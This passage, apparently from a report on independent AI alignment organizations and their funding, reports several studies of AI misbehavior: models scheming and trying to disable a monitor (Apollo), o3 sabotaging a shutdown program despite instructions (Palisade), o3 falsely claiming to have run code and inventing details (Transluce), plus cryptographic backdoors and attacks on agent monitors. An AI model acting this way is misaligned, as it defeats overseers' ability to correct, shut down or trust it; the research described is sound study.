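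That slowdown had not appeared by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided METR's next update, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. At that rate, models would progress from doing a week's work to doing a month's work in seven or eight months.

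The update also gave METR's critics some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how models performed on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff found none of the new evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind, so the headline figure probably overstates progress in choosing what to research.

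### Apollo, Palisade and Transluce

Apollo Research opened in London in May 2023 with eight people, led by Marius Hobbhahn, to study "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it about $2 million, and regrantors at the nonprofit Manifund added $335,000 later that year. Apollo has since grown to about 40 people and become a public benefit corporation. In its best-known result, from December 2024 and listed in its *Scheming research*, Apollo gave six leading models a goal and strongly urged them to pursue it, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Several models schemed, for example by trying to switch off a system that monitored them. This showed that the models could scheme, but the strong urging makes it poor evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

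Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, started Palisade Research in California in 2023. Palisade demonstrates dangerous AI abilities in ways that politicians and the public can easily understand. In 2025 its researchers gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some models sabotaged the shutdown program so that they could finish, and o3 sometimes did so even after the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. MIRI had studied this problem mathematically in 2014, before such models existed. Palisade's experiment does not establish that o3 wanted to survive, since its training may have rewarded it for getting around obstacles, but either explanation is a problem for an operator who needs to shut the model down.

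Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, and Sarah Schwettmann, an interpretability researcher from MIT, launched Transluce in San Francisco in October 2024. The nonprofit builds public tools that use AI to examine other AI systems, because people cannot read millions of records of what models have done. In 2025 its researchers tested an early version of o3 in thousands of conversations, many of which they had another model conduct. They found that o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no means of doing so. When users questioned it, it sometimes invented further details to defend the claim.

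### Moving into the companies' offices

These groups usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model, which an outsider cannot learn by sending the model questions. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than usual.

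In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman promised to do the same. On October 15 Anthropic announced its arrangement with six METR staff, who had roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. The company gave up any right to block METR's reports, but it could require METR to cut material in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR could tell readers whether it thought the cuts were justified.

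Before that announcement, METR had already begun the study it published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers, and interviewed company staff about 15 times. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. When they included other developers' models, the speedup on the main benchmark fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

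OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
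| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a planned test of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, a co-author of the time-horizon paper who now runs the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The nonprofit Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

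In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a particularly large gap, because Apollo's argument is about those models. Transluce can still give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

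Short visits have already been useful. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents and found several new weaknesses.

### Timaeus and the shape of the loss

Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel founded Timaeus in 2023 to study why training produces the behavior that evaluators observe. Its first funding was $143,000 that August from four regrantors at Manifund, including Evan Hubinger, formerly of MIRI, and Ryan Kidd of MATS. Its researchers found that small language models learn in distinct stages, first learning which words tend to follow each other and later learning to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, a much larger organization.

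Its work is based on singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Training lowers a network's "loss", a number that measures its errors. Many different settings of the weights can give almost the same loss, and the theory measures the volume they occupy. The volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks (sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor). The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient.

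A network with a single weight *w* shows how this works:

- If the loss is *w*², it is below ε when *w* lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so the learning coefficient is 1/2.
- If the loss is *w*⁴, *w* can lie anywhere between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The volume is 2ε^(1/4), so the learning coefficient is 1/4.

With ε at 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2. Both losses have their minimum at zero, but the second is much flatter around it. A lower coefficient means the weights need less precision, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

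Watanabe showed that an ideal statistical learner with *n* examples favors the region of weights where *nL* + λ log *n* is smallest, where *L* is the average loss and λ is a coefficient that depends on the region. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 2, and an accurate one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 10. With 100 examples, the crude solution scores about 11 and the accurate one 47, so the learner favors the crude one. With 10,000, the scores are about 218 and 192, so it favors the accurate one. The switch happens abruptly at around 7,100 examples.

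Alignment researchers hope that changes in the coefficient will reveal when a network reorganizes, even if its answers on existing tests look the same. Real networks do not learn in the ideal way the theorem assumes, and researchers can only estimate the coefficient of a large network. The small-model experiments are encouraging because the estimated coefficient changed along with the stages of learning.

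### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal in Europe in 2023 to work only on agent foundations. Leake wanted an alignment solution that would "scale to superintelligence" and hoped that other people's efforts to slow AI down would allow time to find it. Orthogonal planned to stay in touch with MIRI, whose view of the danger it largely shared, and to be cautious about publishing ideas that might make AI more powerful.

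Its main project was QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval," which aimed to give an AI a goal that is fully defined in mathematics, even if nobody can calculate it. A person receives a file containing a question and later produces a file containing an answer. The formal goal refers to what the answer would have been if the question had been different. The AI could then be told to do whatever the person would conclude after a very long chain of such questions. Like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, QACI leaves the choice of values to an idealized process of reflection. It requires a formula that can pick out one file on one computer from a complete description of the universe, and a powerful AI that reliably pursues the goal it is given.

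Leake expected significant progress within months to years. Orthogonal was tiny compared with METR or Apollo, and is a poor guide to where most of the money went. But it opened a month or two after GPT-4 was released, in the same year that evaluation groups multiplied, so not every founder had concluded by then that alignment research should begin with existing models.

### The endings of 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on April 16, 2024, after 19 years. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and later decided not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. Donors had been willing to fund the institute, so its trouble was with the university, which had given it respectability. Bostrom left Oxford and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small nonprofit that studies similarly broad questions.

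That January, Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive a few months earlier, announced that its priorities would now be policy, public communication and research, in that order. MIRI's leaders thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that governments needed to agree to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. By the middle of the year, MIRI had parted with its agent foundations team, some of whom planned to continue independently. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their case to the public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. MIRI continued to do some technical work through a new group that studied how to enforce an international halt, but it was no longer mainly trying to align AI.

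Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team in July 2023, and it lasted less than a year. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. In its best-known experiment, the team trained a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The strong model often did better than the weaker one, though usually not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

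Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic. In June Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company intends to build superintelligence itself, so neither of the team's leaders left to start an independent alignment organization.

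## Larger organizations and a return to theory, 2025–2026

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, no independent organization could fund work on that scale. By late 2026, Resolution, a nonprofit that had opened that June, could, with a $160 million grant. It planned to combine mathematical theory, experiments and AI systems that do much of the research. By September, two institutes for theoretical work on AI safety had followed. The new organizations of 2025 had been smaller and more varied.

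### An AI that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from several donors. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research, has also supported his safety work. Bengio thinks the danger comes mainly from AI agents, because a system that pursues goals in the world may acquire goals its makers did not intend and then resist correction. LawZero therefore plans to build a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions using every plausible theory, weighted by its probability.

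The Scientist AI could check an agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause serious harm. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power station, and three theories about the station fit the data. The numbers here are made up.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
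| B | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The estimated risk is about 2.3%, so a 1% limit would stop the action. A system that had settled on theory A would have reported a risk of 0.1% and allowed the action.

LawZero's Scientist AI resembles the "tool" AI that Holden Karnofsky recommended in 2012, and some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections still apply. Somebody has to specify what counts as harm, and a system trained for accuracy might favor self-fulfilling predictions. Using the Scientist AI to check an agent's actions also works only if it foresees their consequences about as well as the agent does. But LawZero's plan avoids one weakness of Karnofsky's proposal, because it does not need everyone to stop building agents.

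Geodesic, a small group in Cambridge, England, tested whether language models behave worse because their training text includes many stories and essays about AI turning against people. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about badly behaved AI increased misaligned answers on their tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut them from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened but persisted after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The result suggests that adding documents about well-behaved AI could be a cheap precaution for companies, though test answers may differ from what a much more capable model does when it has something to gain.

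### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research at universities and nonprofits around the world. The project is a fund, not an organization in this report's sense, but it brought together several people who founded organizations a year later. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate as an alignment method while at OpenAI, was the institute's chief scientist. The project's advisory board included Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

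The fund mostly gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, in subjects including computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. It grew to more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI said it had no influence over which projects the fund chose. It said it supported theory because, if today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances, the world will need ideas from people who were not relying on them.

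### Resolution

Irving left the UK institute to lead Resolution, first called Sequent, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, which had used singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many in Berkeley and others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

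Resolution's founders believe that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that companies' methods are "essentially reactive", meaning they may work without giving anyone a way to predict when they will fail. Tests can show that a model behaves well in situations researchers control, but Resolution wants reasons to believe that it will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world, where researchers lack that control. It does not expect a complete proof. It plans to try many approaches at once, any of which could fail, in the hope that one success would give people more confidence before they train a superintelligence.

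Small nonprofits were already working on most of these approaches. Resolution argues that a large organization is useful because progress in one area may fill a gap in another. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but not which behavior to encourage, and debate might supply that judgment. If separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months, they would have few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrived. A large organization can also afford better security, which AI companies may require before sharing their strongest models. To keep some of the advantages of small teams, Resolution gives its research directors considerable freedom over what they study and whom they hire, though they all report to Irving.

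The founders also considered joining an AI company. They stayed outside one partly because "we might need to yell." If they find only evidence that alignment is very hard, they expect it to be easier to say so as an independent organization. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence for the same reason in *“Alignment is not on track”; FrontierCode; and synthetic research interns*, even though the organization might criticize his own company.

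### Two institutes for theorists

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in August 2026. Its founders were the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to RESI, it will look for precise definitions of safety and for mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyze before using them. Its working groups may also study economic incentives and law.

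The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) followed in September. Its co-founder and scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop advanced models. It will skip academic peer review to release results quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

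MIRI had also hoped to attract mathematicians in 2013, but few senior academics came to its workshops and little independent work followed. MAISI can offer its visitors a whole semester, the company of a Fields medalist, and contact with real AI systems. Mathematicians also have more reason to be interested than in 2013. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, Tsimerman has said that AI is going to end mathematics as a profession. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he argues that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of a technology precisely.

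MAISI is harder to classify as independent than the other two. Tsimerman, who directs its science, took leave from Toronto in 2026 to work on AI safety at OpenAI, a frontier company. MAISI has charitable funding and OpenAI does not own it, so it meets this report's definition unless OpenAI starts directing its research. But his job would be relevant to readers if MAISI ever published a judgment on OpenAI's models.

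Trillium Labs, which Nathan Lambert described as new in November 2026, falls outside the definition. Lambert previously led work on the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI. Trillium studies post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant, and publishes its methods. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists six neglected research questions. One, how to create a model's character, directly concerns safety, while the others are mostly about making models more capable or efficient. Trillium may still prove useful to alignment researchers, as EleutherAI's open models did.

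### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge answers they could not work out themselves. Two AIs argue for different answers, a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner, and training rewards the AI that won. The three researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that telling the truth would be the best strategy.

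A chess problem shows why this might work. Suppose a judge wants to know whether White can force a win within ten turns. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 590 trillion possible sequences, far too many to examine. But two AIs can settle the question by playing a single game, with the one that says White can win playing White. The judge only checks whether White won within ten turns. If White can force a win, the first AI can win by playing perfectly, whatever its opponent does. Otherwise, the other AI can prevent the win by playing perfectly.

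Arguments about other subjects could follow the same pattern. For example, one AI says a program is safe, its opponent names the part it thinks is faulty, and they argue about smaller and smaller parts until the judge can check the remaining disagreement directly.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this idea precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing time or memory they require. They imagined a judge limited to calculations whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. If a single untrusted adviser gives this judge evidence, the judge can answer questions in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. With two debaters who both play optimally, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically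 long time. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The result belongs to a line of work on interactive proofs that Goldwasser helped start in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power checks a claim by questioning a more powerful prover that it does not trust. RESI and Resolution both have intellectual roots in this work.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple neural network that could see only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, claimed that it showed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. Competition between debaters helped a weak judge in this experiment, but every pixel they revealed was accurate, whereas real arguments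 may contain false claims.

### When nobody can find the mistake

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. Ought's experiment with film reviews showed that the second assumption can be unrealistic, since participants often disagreed about a single step. Relaxing the first assumption causes a subtler problem, obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020.

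Suppose a dishonest debater says that a very large number is prime, and divides this into two claims, that the number has no factor in a lower range and none in a higher one. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater may know that one of the claims is false but have no practical way to find out which. If it has to choose, it will often choose wrongly, and the dishonest debater will win. In this case the honest debater could show the judge the test instead. But a mistake in a long argument about whether a plan is safe might be just as hard to find, with no such test available.

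In 2025 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate that deals with part of the problem. One AI breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other gives a probability for each instead of having to identify the false one. The method works under certain conditions, one of which is that slight errors in these probabilities do not change the conclusion. This is progress on the theory, but nobody yet knows how many of the arguments people care about meet that condition.

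### What an asymptotic guarantee would promise

Even a debate game in which honesty is the best strategy is useful only if training produces honest players. Resolution therefore wants asymptotic guarantees. Such a guarantee means that the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level if the developer makes certain quantities large enough, such as training time or the amount of data. For a training process with *n* rounds, it could have this form:

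**For every ε > 0 there is a number N such that P(unsafe behavior) ≤ ε whenever n ≥ N.**

The developer chooses ε, which might be one in a million, and the theorem shows that enough training will reach it. But *N* could be enormous. Suppose researchers proved that the chance of unsafe behavior is at most 10/√*n*. A million rounds would bring the limit down to 1%, but reaching one in a million would take 100 trillion. The developer would learn even less from a theorem that did not specify the rate, because it would be true for any finite *N*, however large.

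A low probability of unsafe decisions may also not be enough. A model that makes a million decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, will make about one unsafe decision a day. That may be acceptable if an unsafe decision can do only minor harm, but not if a single one can be catastrophic. In 2025 Pfau, Irving and two colleagues outlined an argument for the safety of an AI trained by debate, and limited the argument to uses that can tolerate some errors.

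Researchers have proved asymptotic guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a program that keeps a separate score for every action in every situation will eventually learn the best actions if it tries every action in each situation often enough and adjusts its scores properly. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so it cannot keep all these scores separate, and its training may settle on a strategy that is far from the best. A capable model might even avoid behavior that it expects training to reinforce. Resolution acknowledges that debate would be useless if its safe strategies existed but practical training could not reach them.

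Resolution aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about the training process, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to change real training so that the assumptions come closer to being true. This could be useful because engineers would know which assumptions to test. But a theorem does not cover a system that almost meets its conditions, and the danger might come from the conditions that the system fails to meet. Resolution will need experiments to find out how much of a guarantee holds in practice.

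### Why cryptographers are optimistic

RESI compares AI safety with the early history of encryption. For a long time, people invented codes, other people broke them, and the inventors fixed the flaws. This changed when researchers defined security and designed systems that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI hopes to do the same for superintelligence, so that developers can establish that a system is safe before using it, instead of testing and repairing it afterward.

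One of these definitions, which Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the 1980s, describes a game. An attacker chooses two messages and receives an encrypted copy of one of them, chosen at random. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess which message it was noticeably more than half the time. The definition covers every feasible attack, including those that nobody has thought of, and alignment researchers would like the same coverage for an AI that may be cleverer than its testers.

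Two of RESI's founders had already used cryptography to show a limit of testing. In 2022 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues considered a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier, such as one that approves loans, and hides a backdoor in it. Anyone with a secret key can slightly alter an application so that the classifier approves it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone without the key cannot find such an application through any amount of testing. This strongly supports RESI's claim that tests cannot prove the absence of a problem, but it concerns deliberate sabotage and gives little indication of how often training creates such weaknesses by accident.

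The analogy is weaker for writing the definition. "The attacker cannot tell which message was encrypted" captures most of what people want from encryption, but no sentence captures what they want from AI nearly as well, as Yudkowsky's long struggle to specify human values showed. RESI could begin with narrower properties, such as a guarantee that an AI cannot send information out of a sealed computer. A set of these guarantees would be valuable, but it might not rule out the harm that matters most.

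Cryptographers also design their systems from simple operations, whereas nobody designs the computations inside a neural network. RESI may respond by putting a mechanism with a proven guarantee around a network that nobody understands. People often get past encryption without breaking it, for example by stealing a password, and a superintelligence would look for similar routes. RESI plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions into larger systems.

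Cryptographic guarantees also depend on assumptions, such as that a certain mathematical problem can't be solved quickly. RESI says that the main inventions of modern cryptography have withstood decades of attack. But *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the US government stated on December 2, 2026, that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. If an assumption fails, cryptographers can often keep the definition and replace the system, but people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. A superintelligence would also be better than any previous attacker at finding false assumptions.

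### Can AI make theory fast enough?

The slow pace of theory was the obvious objection to starting theoretical institutes in 2026. MIRI worked for four years on logical uncertainty before it published *Logical Induction*, and ARC had spent about as long on heuristic arguments without producing a method for large models. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive sooner than that, but they argue that theorists can now work faster with AI.

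They pointed to two developments. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, so AI could run experiments. Models had also begun to do original mathematics, most strikingly in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. More results followed that summer. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. But even with nine failures for every success, each solution would have cost less than $20,000, far less than employing a mathematician for a year.

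Resolution also argues that theory is easier to automate than purely experimental work, because a proof gives researchers a second way to reject bad ideas. Its founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments." A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates why having two kinds of checks could help so much. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 research ideas, of which 50 are sound. Each check accepts 90% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones.

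| Stage | Sound ideas left | Unsound ideas left | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After a theoretical check | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| After an independent experiment as well | About 41 | About 10 | 81% |
| After an experiment that repeats half the same mistakes | About 41 | About 48 | 46% |

The main danger, shown in the last row, is that an AI system that misunderstands a problem may repeat the misunderstanding in both its proof and its experiment. The experiment then adds much less evidence than it appears to. Resolution plans to have models from different companies check one another's work, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

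*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, discusses this kind of worry at length. Even language models that are not trying to deceive anyone make mistakes, and these can be very hard to catch in research that relies on judgment. The OpenAI model that worked on Erdős's conjecture had a clear question, and mathematicians could verify its answer. In alignment, researchers still have to decide what to prove. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that "safe" in the theorem means what people need it to mean. Karnofsky made much the same point in 2012 about a proof that 100 experts had checked.

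Resolution accepts much of this. Its founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that the best human researchers are still better at it than machines. They want people to choose the questions while models do most of the proving and testing, and they say they are not confident that this will work in time. They therefore disagree with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how often people would notice that a line of research had gone wrong. Resolution could provide evidence on this by planting mistakes in automated research and counting how many its staff catch.

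Another weakness in the argument for speed is that the same tools help the companies. If AI doubles the pace of both alignment and capabilities research, alignment researchers get no more done before models become dangerous. They benefit only if theory speeds up more than capabilities research. The 2026 results in mathematics make this more plausible than it was a year earlier, but proving theorems is only one part of alignment research.

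### More than a billion dollars a year

Coefficient Giving funded two of the three large theoretical organizations founded in 2026, along with much other work. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

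| Recipient | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Over two years |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Over three years |
| MAISI | $10 million | Initial grant |

Theory appears to have been a lower priority for Coefficient Giving than the table suggests. Resolution and MAISI together account for no more than 17% of the year's expected commitments, and part of Resolution's budget will pay for experiments. Theory returned mainly through new organizations, while older groups that study existing AI, such as Redwood and Epoch, also received far more money than before.

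Coefficient Giving said it grew because it thought AI capable of transforming the world might arrive within a few years, and because it wanted organizations to be ready for a possible wave of donations from people with shares in AI companies. It encouraged grantees to ask for larger budgets, especially for computing and salaries. It also reduced the number of people who must approve a typical grant to two, including the person who investigated it.

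Funding became much faster. Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant in six weeks, and MAISI's approval took 12 days. In 2016 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's papers before giving it $500,000. Perhaps the founders' reputations made a long investigation unnecessary. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but neither a medal nor a reputation shows that an institute's research will make AI safer, and that is difficult to investigate in 12 days.

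### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first, and its grant includes a small budget for supporting researchers elsewhere. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. Until then, Resolution, the largest theoretical organization in the field, could shrink or close if Coefficient Giving changed its mind. Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood, Epoch and many smaller groups, so if it is wrong about which research matters, most of them could be affected at once.

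Cari Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS (2026) that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025, across all its causes, from donors other than her and Dustin Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organizations such as Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Governments have started their own institutes but have struggled to keep staff. Irving, for example, left the UK institute.

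Dependence on AI company shares is mostly a problem for the future. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. The price fell below that within a week, but by December 4 it was roughly $120. A promised gift of a million shares would have changed in value by more than $37 million in about two weeks. An organization can protect itself by asking for cash or selling donated shares immediately, but it cannot control how much donors feel able to give.

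The source of the money may matter more than its changing value. Resolution wants to be free to "yell" if it concludes that AI companies are heading for disaster. Doing so would mean criticizing the companies that made its potential donors rich, and a successful warning could reduce those donors' fortunes. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was not "the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's shareholders would give through it. An endowment or a long grant with no conditions would protect an organization better than any donor's good intentions.

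### Too few people to fund, and too few to fund them

By 2026 the field lacked experienced people more than money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* raised the possibility that donations would arrive faster than anyone could absorb them. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of people by recruiting senior researchers whom other new organizations need as founders. It took most of its own leaders from two existing groups when it was founded. It does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so it will train few of the researchers who might replace the senior ones it recruits.

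Coefficient Giving responded with *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organizations. It describes payments to anyone who recommends a successful founder, a talent scout program, and events where people can present their plans. Coefficient Giving particularly hopes to attract staff from frontier AI companies. This would reverse the movement of 2016 to 2020, when companies hired people who might have founded independent organizations. It could also produce founders who know how to build AI but have little experience of alignment research and would still need to hire some of the same scarce experts.

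Grantmakers were scarce too. In a hiring appeal in May 2026, Coefficient Giving said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It had closed an open call for proposals so that staff could look for founders, and then extended the deadline for job applications because too few people applied.

A reader who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that grantmakers were the problem. He named five organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Palisade, that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away millions after a month or two of work by temporary staff, so he could not see why Coefficient Giving needed more. Coefficient Giving replied that some groups were deliberately looking for other donors, that some uses of money were good but not good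 enough to fund, and that it could not reexamine every grantee every few months.

The reply is reasonable for groups waiting in a queue, but it is also a partial concession to the reader's point. Coefficient Giving had decided that creating new organizations deserved much of its staff's limited time, while some existing ones could have spent more money immediately. Another reader thought Coefficient Giving should first examine publicly what had gone wrong with its $30 million grant to OpenAI, which had also been a new organization with famous researchers and an ambitious plan.

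## Whether foundings came in waves: the counts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the fullest public list of groups working on technical AI safety. Each of the list's 70 rows gives a founding year, a category and an estimate of staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time researchers as one. McAleese fitted exponential curves to the data for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of active organizations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

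At a constant growth rate, the time a quantity takes to double is:

**doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate)**

The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.215, or about 3.2 years, for organizations and about 3.6 years for staff. An exponential curve has no peaks or troughs, so if foundings came in waves, the yearly figures should rise above and fall below the curve by more than chance would explain.

### Foundings by year

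McAleese's list covers much more than independent alignment organizations, so the counts here leave out 27 of its entries, along with one duplicate row. Thirteen of the 27 are professors' research groups, four are safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, four are companies that sell security for AI products, two are British government bodies, two are individual researchers, and one is a student team. The last is GoodAI, a Czech company that set out to build general AI. The counts include training programs, shared offices and borderline cases such as EleutherAI and Epoch AI.

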